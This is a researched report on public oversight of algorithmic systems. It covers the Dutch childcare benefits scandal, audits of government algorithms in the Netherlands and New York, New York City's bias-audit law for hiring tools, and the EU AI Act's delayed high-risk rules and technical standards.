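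The model was therefore only one part of the affair, and the parliamentary inquiry did not examine its use of nationality, but the data protection authority did. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports the regulator's finding that in May 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on more than 1.4 million people, which it should have removed in 2014. The regulator also ruled that using applicants' nationality in the risk model was discriminatory. It did not have to show how many parents had lost money as a result, because the tax authority should not have used their nationality at all. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the dual-nationality data.

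The inquiry committee began work in July 2020, studied government papers, and questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), came out that December and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The whole government resigned a month later. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people were wrongly labelled as fraudsters.

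In this case, oversight without metrics worked well only at the end. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a clause for cases of hardship, although the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had recommended one in 2004. Until October 2019, the Council's judicial division, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the policy of reclaiming the full benefit. Parents who appealed could bring evidence about their own cases to a judge, but for years this mostly did little to help them.

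Counting the people affected might have shortened the affair. Officials told the social affairs minister in a memorandum in early 2013 that parents at one agency were having to repay large sums, but he did not ask for more information. The junior finance minister received statistics on the anti-fraud team's results in 2015 and 2016, but nothing about its methods or the consequences for parents. When the national ombudsman exposed the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, the next junior minister took it for an isolated case and did not grasp the full scale until June 2019. The tax authority measured the money it recovered because it had to earn back a €25 million budget for extra checks every year. It could also have counted how many parents lost a full year's allowance over a minor error, without any agreement with other agencies, if someone in authority had wanted to know.

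The Dutch state has been slow to compensate victims of the childcare benefits scandal and has also paid people who were not victims. Many parents were still waiting for effective redress in February 2024, when the Dutch House of Representatives published a second, broader inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"). The first couple to testify were still trying to get their children back from foster care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The state also paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to findings by the newspaper NRC reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At the standard payment of €30,000 each, that comes to €600 million.

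### Auditors who write their own criteria

An audit office can investigate without a victim's complaint, but it needs criteria. When the Netherlands Court of Audit began examining algorithms for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the government had no list of basic requirements for them. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an account in a journal for public auditors, reports that few guidelines existed anywhere. The auditors therefore wrote their own criteria in consultation with government bodies.

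They then chose nine algorithms in current use, favouring those that were risky or affected many people. Some were simple, like the one that matches traffic fines to addresses, and others helped decide who received housing benefit or was medically fit to drive. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The auditors looked for risky cases, so this result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

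Most of the faults were gaps in control. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The national identity office used outsourced software to assess the quality of passport photographs and could not independently verify the results, which could lead to discrimination. The auditors could establish this without knowing how often the software was wrong, but without that figure they could not say whether it was any worse for people with dark skin than for others.

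One of the algorithms that failed was the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated the probability of particular crimes in each, using recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. The auditors faulted the police for not checking it for bias. But as the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, they also said they could not conclude whether it had discriminated without examining the algorithm more closely.

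The police disputed the audit's criteria, which would have been harder to do under a shared standard. In November 2022 the minister told members, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), that the auditors had applied the wrong law by testing CAS against the GDPR, because a separate act governs police data. The police had failed one requirement, a data-protection assessment, that they believed the correct law did not impose on CAS. The minister conceded that nobody could predict the result of a test under the correct law. The police did promise a broader assessment and an internal study of the remaining risks of bias. An audit office that writes its own criteria can start at once, but the body under audit may then argue about the criteria instead of its conduct.

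Police began phasing out CAS in December 2025, according to the government's Algorithm Register page *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. That was ten years after they introduced it and three and a half years after the audit. The next justice minister said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that CAS no longer met the police's own standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. He did not mention the audit as a reason. Asked whether CAS had ever had clear goals and measurable criteria of success, he said that the results of prevention are hard to measure and that its exact value to police work had been unclear. Although a forum can reject a system without measuring its benefits, the lack of measurement can also let an agency keep one running for a decade.

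The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have also shared their methods in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which they published in 2020 and have since revised. For each stage of a project, from data management to the model's use in practice, it lists risks to look for and questions to ask, including questions about unequal treatment. It gives auditors a common procedure but sets no universal pass mark for accuracy or fairness. Public auditors have managed without standards agreed by governments, but they have had to develop some of their own.

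Public auditors have also produced counts that governments lacked. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their use of AI and counted 433 systems, past and present, of which 167 were still experimental. For more than half of these systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. Only 5%, about 22 systems, appeared in the public register. The report also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

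New York's auditors found that oversight depended on how agencies interpreted the definition of AI. In April 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, an elected official who audits the state and its cities, reported on four state agencies. *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a post on the law blog NYPPL, summarises the results. The state had no inventory of its AI systems. The motor vehicles department had not applied its AI rules to its face-recognition software because it had decided that the software was not AI, although the state's definition covered it. The office for the aging was unsure whether the definition covered a talking device that it gives to lonely older people.

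None of the four agencies had regularly checked its systems for accuracy and bias. The prisons department used software to monitor inmates' phone calls, and the supplier described how it reduced bias, but the department did not measure how often the software was wrong. Auditors can usefully criticise an agency for failing to measure errors, but prisoners and legislators can't know whether the software works well until somebody measures them.

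The agencies mostly accepted DiNapoli's recommendations, but New York City shows how slow the response can be. DiNapoli criticised its management of AI in 2023. In a follow-up three years later, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), he found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had produced definitions and begun to assess risks, but it still had no complete inventory and no consistent standards across its agencies. Agencies reported their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary. (DiNapoli's office has separately audited the city's enforcement of its law on hiring tools.)

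### Bans

A legislature can avoid the question of how well a system works by prohibiting it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several practices, including indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build face-recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition. An employer who reads emotions from workers' faces breaks the EU rule even if the software is 99% accurate, so no one has to agree on how to measure accuracy.

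However, a ban still needs a shared definition, and its wording can greatly affect which systems it covers. The AI Act forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. CAS scored squares on a map, so on the minister's account it would have fallen outside that ban. The word "solely" also leaves room for systems that add other evidence about the person. Enforcing the ban also depends on finding the practice, which is difficult in a city that has no complete list of its own software.

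Prohibition suits practices that a society would reject even if they worked perfectly. It is less useful for credit scoring or sorting job applications, where many people would accept software that made fewer mistakes than a human clerk and object to software that made more. They need some measurement of how often each makes mistakes to tell which kind of software they have.

### What case-by-case oversight misses

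Delay is the most obvious weakness. In each of these cases, years passed between an early official warning or legal challenge and a decisive result.

| Case | Early warning or challenge | Decisive result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Council of State criticises the breadth of the data, 2014 | Court strikes down the law, February 2020 | About 6 years |
| Childcare benefits | Memorandum to a minister, early 2013 | Inquiry report, December 2020 | Almost 8 years |
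| Robodebt | Internal legal advice, 2014 | Government concedes in court, November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Houston | Lawsuit, 2014 | Settlement, October 2017 | About 3 years |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Austrian court rules for CK, 2019 | EU court defines the explanation due, February 2025 | Over 5 years |

Common metrics would not necessarily have led to faster action. Australian officials went ahead with averaging despite legal advice against it, and a published error rate would probably not have swayed them more. The argument for counting cases is much stronger in the Dutch benefits affair, because ministers repeatedly thought a widespread practice had affected only a few unlucky families.

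A successful challenge to one system also does not always change how government agencies behave. In July 2024, more than four years after the SyRI judgment, the Dutch data protection authority warned that agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Four of the five cases in the table concerned public bodies, and they were decided on grounds that apply mainly to the state. A government needs legal authority to demand a debt, and a public school district owes its teachers a fair procedure before it dismisses them. A private company usually needs no statute to turn down a job applicant. The ruling in the Austrian case applied to a company because the GDPR also binds businesses, but it gave CK a right to an explanation, not to the contract.

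Most of these forums also act only after someone notices a problem. Robodebt sent people demands for money, and CK knew about the refused phone contract. The people SyRI flagged might never find out, so organisations had to bring the case on principle. An applicant whom a hiring tool places on the second page of a recruiter's list hears nothing, like everyone else who did not get the job, and so has little reason to suspect the tool.

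Small harms spread over many people are the hardest to reach this way. Suppose a system selects 5% of native-born benefit claimants for a fraud investigation and 6% of those born abroad, although both groups cheat equally often. Among 10,000 claimants born abroad, it selects 600, of whom 100 would not have been investigated if the system had treated the groups alike. But there is a five-in-six chance that any one of the 600 would have been selected anyway, so none of them can show that bias was probably the reason, even though it caused 100 of the investigations.

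Reading individual files will not reveal such a gap, and a small sample may not either. With 400 claimants from each group, we would expect 20 selections against 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 from each, we would expect 500 against 600, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 times. Someone therefore has to collect thousands of records and count them the same way. A court-appointed expert or a city's own analysts could do this for a single system, as Amsterdam did when it tested a model for checking welfare applications. But finding out whether Amsterdam's system treats people better than Rotterdam's would require both cities to use the same counting method.

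## What happened when New York City required one metric for hiring tools?

New York City requires employers to measure bias in hiring tools the same way. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an outside auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios and must publish them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published any ratios, and many of the published ratios reveal little about how the employer's own applicants fared. A better metric would have fixed only some of these problems.

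### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank people applying for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

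These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the suppliers that build the tools. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to the city's limited power, since most suppliers are probably based elsewhere. They interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and heard that employers often had to persuade suppliers to hand over the data for an audit.

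The law fully settles only one of the four things that can be standardized, the definition of the ratio. It leaves much of the procedure to the auditor and sets no pass mark. It lists what the public summary must contain, but doesn't prescribe a format or a central place to file it.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the formulas in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate.

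Suppose a tool considers 200 men and 200 women, and sends 60 of the men and 40 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. Men have the highest rate, so their impact ratio is 1. The ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which means a woman was two-thirds as likely as a man to go through.

Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor finds the median score across all applicants, then calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

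The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, because a combination can show a gap that the broader groups don't. DCWP gives an invented example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. But only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, and 3 of them scored above the median. If one more had, their ratio would have been 0.44.

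To avoid such jumps, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This also hides what happens to these groups. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

A high ratio is no evidence that the tool is good at picking staff. A lottery would score close to 1 in a large pool of applicants. As McCormack and Schwarz, in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, point out for the New York Civil Liberties Union, the audits do not test whether a tool works as its supplier advertises. They also leave out age and disability, so an audit under this law would not address the age claim against Workday. (Other fairness metrics exist, some of which conflict mathematically with one another.)

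### The missing pass mark

American employers usually compare an impact ratio with 0.8. This threshold comes from a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule. Under the rule, officials generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. In the example, the ratio would have reached 0.8 if 48 of the 200 women had gone through instead of 40.

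The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to justify its practice, and one with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose in court. Federal support for this approach may also be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcement based on unequal results contradicts the main federal statute on job discrimination.

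Local Law 144 does not set a threshold, at 0.8 or any other value. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to take any specific action in response to audit results. The employer in the example could publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, unless another law against discrimination prohibited it.

The law relies on publicity. In theory, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and those employers would then demand fairer tools. Wright and colleagues doubt that applicants can use the published figures to choose sensibly, because nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters. Someone who sees a ratio of 0.67 and asks for a human to read their application might face more bias as a result.

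Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. Publishing a ratio of 0.67 would satisfy the city but give useful evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case could cost far more. They suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. That would give the city a reason to act on a bad result, but it could also make employers below the minimum more eager to hide their figures, unless the law protected those that published honestly from some of the legal consequences.

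### Employers decide whether the law applies

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. But the researchers drew their sample partly from employers already known to have posted audits, so the share of ordinary employers that post audits may be even lower than the 5% they found.

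These numbers do not show that most employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. The first bases 51% of its decision on the score and 49% on a recruiter's opinion, so it needs an audit. The second bases 49% on the score and 51% on the recruiter's opinion, and never lets the score overrule the recruiter, so it doesn't need one. Applicants would have no way of knowing which weights an employer used.

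Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might use one that falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. When they asked employers to correct any mistakes in the findings, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. This is another version of Santoro's denominator problem, because nobody can calculate what share of covered employers comply without knowing how many employers the law covers.

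The wording of the definition was politically contested. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that civil-society groups often wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it. The test stayed in the final rules. Interviewees familiar with the law's drafting said that AI suppliers and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

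Improving the impact ratio would not bring any more employers under the law. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would also be a common definition, but it would establish which tools to measure rather than the formula for measuring them.

### Faults in the formula

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the audits themselves. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit usually covered one tool for one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

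The 53% figure counts audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found nine below 0.8 out of 386. Those ratios came from 13 distinct reports, with about 30 in each, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both studies may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

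Auditors even applied the formula differently, which can make the same tool look better or worse. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest one. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 40%, 30% and 20%, and the first has only ten members. An auditor who uses the first group as the comparison gives the third a ratio of 0.5. An auditor who thinks ten people are too few uses the second group instead, which gives the third group 0.67 and the first 1.33.

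The scoring rate has a more serious fault, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. McCormack and Schwarz imagine a tool that scores applicants from one to ten. One employer might interview everyone who scores above five, and another only those who score nine or more. If 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 28 of these are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews. The ratio falls to 0.43, yet an audit based on the scoring rate could still accurately report 0.92.

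A better metric would fix both problems. The city could specify the comparison groups, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects how employers use those scores.

### Faults in the data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. McCormack and Schwarz describe one audit that calculated ratios by race for 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicants' race was unknown.

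Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and it rejected them all, it selected 40 of 250 women, or 16%. If it selected them all, the figure is 90 of 250, or 36%. With the rate for men still at 30%, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, although the audit would report 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share was still 28%.

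DCWP forbids auditors to guess missing data on race or sex, but Groves and colleagues heard that some infer it from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

Another problem is that employers may pool their data. An employer can rely on an audit of many companies' applicants if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The companies need not be hiring for similar jobs, and there is no minimum contribution. Suppose a small employer and a large one use the same tool:

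| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Large employer | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 475 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The small employer could post the pooled figure of 0.95, even though women who applied to it were half as likely as men to succeed. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same analyses.

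Auditors also have a good deal of freedom in choosing data. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, they may use "test data". DCWP set no requirements for test data, to let good practice develop. About 16% of the reports used it, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. With enough random scores, about half of every group will be above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

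Real data also leave room for choice, because the law does not say which months or regions an audit must cover. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do so, but a reader of the published summary might not be able to tell if someone had.

These problems need procedural rules, such as a fixed period for the data and a separate result for each employer. A better metric could show the uncertainty, as the range from 0.53 to 1.2 does, but no formula can supply the missing race data for 40 million applicants.

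### Enforcement

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to complain. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

DiNapoli's office audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached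 the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote the post for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires.

The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The count may be too high, since the city had not fully investigated them. But the sample probably included some of the more diligent employers, because all 32 had published something.

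Two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies, and one found 1 problem while the other found 17, which shows how little a common rule achieves without careful checking. DLA Piper notes that DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Clearer criteria might have narrowed the gap, but reviewers would still have had to apply them.

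DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Because DCWP relies on complaints and seldom receives them, it is poorly placed to judge how widespread non-compliance is.

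### The case for thin audits

The law's defenders can fairly reply that most of this criticism depends on documents the law produced. The state auditors could check DCWP's work on the 32 companies because those companies had posted their audits, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed them. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the law requires each summary to state how many people's race or sex was unknown. Before 2023, an outsider would have had little chance of learning that an audit had left out 40 million applications.

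The audits may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law had made clients think about responsible uses of AI. Another auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made first. None of this shows that discrimination has fallen, and a company that gives up its software may go back to recruiters who are more biased.

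Audit reports can also disappear from public view. DCWP had no public collection of audits when Gerchick and colleagues were writing, and some employers had replaced their 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use. The New York Civil Liberties Union keeps copies of some reports that employers have taken down. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, in a standard, machine-readable format, before they use the tool. This common reporting format would help outsiders even if the formula stayed the same.

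The city became more active in 2026. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. DCWP also has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them.

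Those analysts could do for many more companies what DiNapoli's staff did for 32. They could also ask employers how much weight they give a tool's score, which job-seekers and researchers cannot find out on their own. But under the 2023 definition, an employer that gives the score 49% of the weight could avoid having to publish an audit.

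## Why did the EU delay its rules for high-risk AI until standards were ready?

The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI mainly because the technical standards for showing companies how to comply were not ready. Unlike New York's hiring law, which contains a formula, the EU's AI Act states duties in general words and relies on standards bodies for the technical detail. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but days beforehand an amendment moved them to December 2027, whether or not the standards are finished by then.

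The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in certain products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

### From legal duty to technical standard

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Articles 10, 14 and 15 of the Act set no numerical thresholds for these duties. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

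Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act does not specify which metric. One supplier of CV-scoring software could report how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters. Another could report how many of the people its software recommended were still in the job a year later. An employer could not tell from these figures which product was better.

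The EU has regulated many products this way since the 1980s, with legislators setting the essential requirements and technical experts writing the detail. For toys, the detail can be very exact. A toy for children under three fails if a loose part fits inside a small test cylinder.

For AI, the process has five steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular duties.
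2. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft each standard.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in an "enquiry" and normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if it is satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
5. The law then presumes that a system that conforms to the standard meets the duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* names Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties on accuracy, data and human oversight.

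This last step is the "presumption of conformity". Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't must convince the authorities that its method satisfies the Act. If a provider has followed the standard, an authority that objects must show that the system still doesn't satisfy the Act.

The standards also affect who checks some systems. Providers of hiring tools assess their own products before selling them, with or without standards. A provider of face-recognition software for identifying people in a crowd may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation approved by a government. If there are no standards and no notified bodies, the provider cannot lawfully sell the software in the EU once the duties apply.

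The Commission's substitute is "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself and that carry the same presumption. Article 41 allows them only after the Commission has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected there within a reasonable time. Representatives of national governments vote on the specifications, but the European Parliament does not. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

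### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that let them publish a draft without a formal vote if its enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that small groups of experts already active on the committee would finish the drafts. This saves time, but a union or charity that found a mistake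 during the enquiry might see it published anyway.

The missed deadlines met one of the conditions for common specifications, though the Commission could still have argued that it expected standards within a reasonable time. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay instead. The duties would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case they never were.

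*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises reactions to the proposed delay. SME United, which represents small businesses, thought it necessary to tie the dates to standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported a delay but preferred fixed dates. Campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for any change to the timetable, and the consumer organisation BEUC was also concerned about the delay. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it regarded its amendments as "technical in nature".

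Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates.

| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that tools are available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

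The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. Recital 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and delays in setting up national authorities. It also warns of "a significant increase in implementation costs" if the original date stood. Missing standards were thus only part of the problem, since even a complete set would not have helped much in a country with nobody to enforce the Act.

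Parliament and the Council set the final dates at the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. This prevented the Commission and the standards bodies from controlling the timing, but it also ruled out an earlier start. If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, the duties will apply without them, unless legislators postpone the date again.

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that this exemption covers further copies of the same model. A supplier that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended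 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### What the standards contain so far

By October 2026, the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others were still in development, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, shows how much was unfinished in July.

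| Subject | What the Act requires | Standard in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Written policies and procedures for running the provider's work | Listed in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Unfinished |
| Data and bias | "Sufficiently representative" data, and checks for bias | Unfinished |
| Human oversight | A design that people can effectively oversee | Unfinished |
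| Accuracy and robustness | "An appropriate level" | Unfinished |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC, which helped to write the standard, welcomes it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An inspector could use it to check whether a supplier of hiring software has a testing procedure and keeps records, but not whether the software treats applicants fairly.

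The draft on risk management comes closer to addressing how much harm is too much, but it lets the provider decide. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sent out for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If one supplier of hiring software accepted an impact ratio of 0.75 for older applicants and another insisted on 0.90, both could follow the draft as long as they justified and documented their choices. An authority could object that 0.75 was too low, but the draft contains no figure to support that objection.

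The draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, an approach that comes from product safety. A manufacturer can estimate how often a battery will catch fire and how badly it will burn someone. The severity of losing a job opportunity because of one's age is much harder to estimate. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, but providers still have to make that judgement.

Any shared metrics are more likely to come from the unfinished standards on bias, data and accuracy. The bias draft has "measures" in its title, and another draft covers methods for evaluating computer vision. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness for January 2027. A common pass mark seems less likely because the framework is meant for every sector, and no single error rate would suit both exam marking and policing. The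 standards may therefore give Europe shared definitions and procedures but let each provider choose its own pass mark, which an authority or a court could challenge.

### The case for waiting

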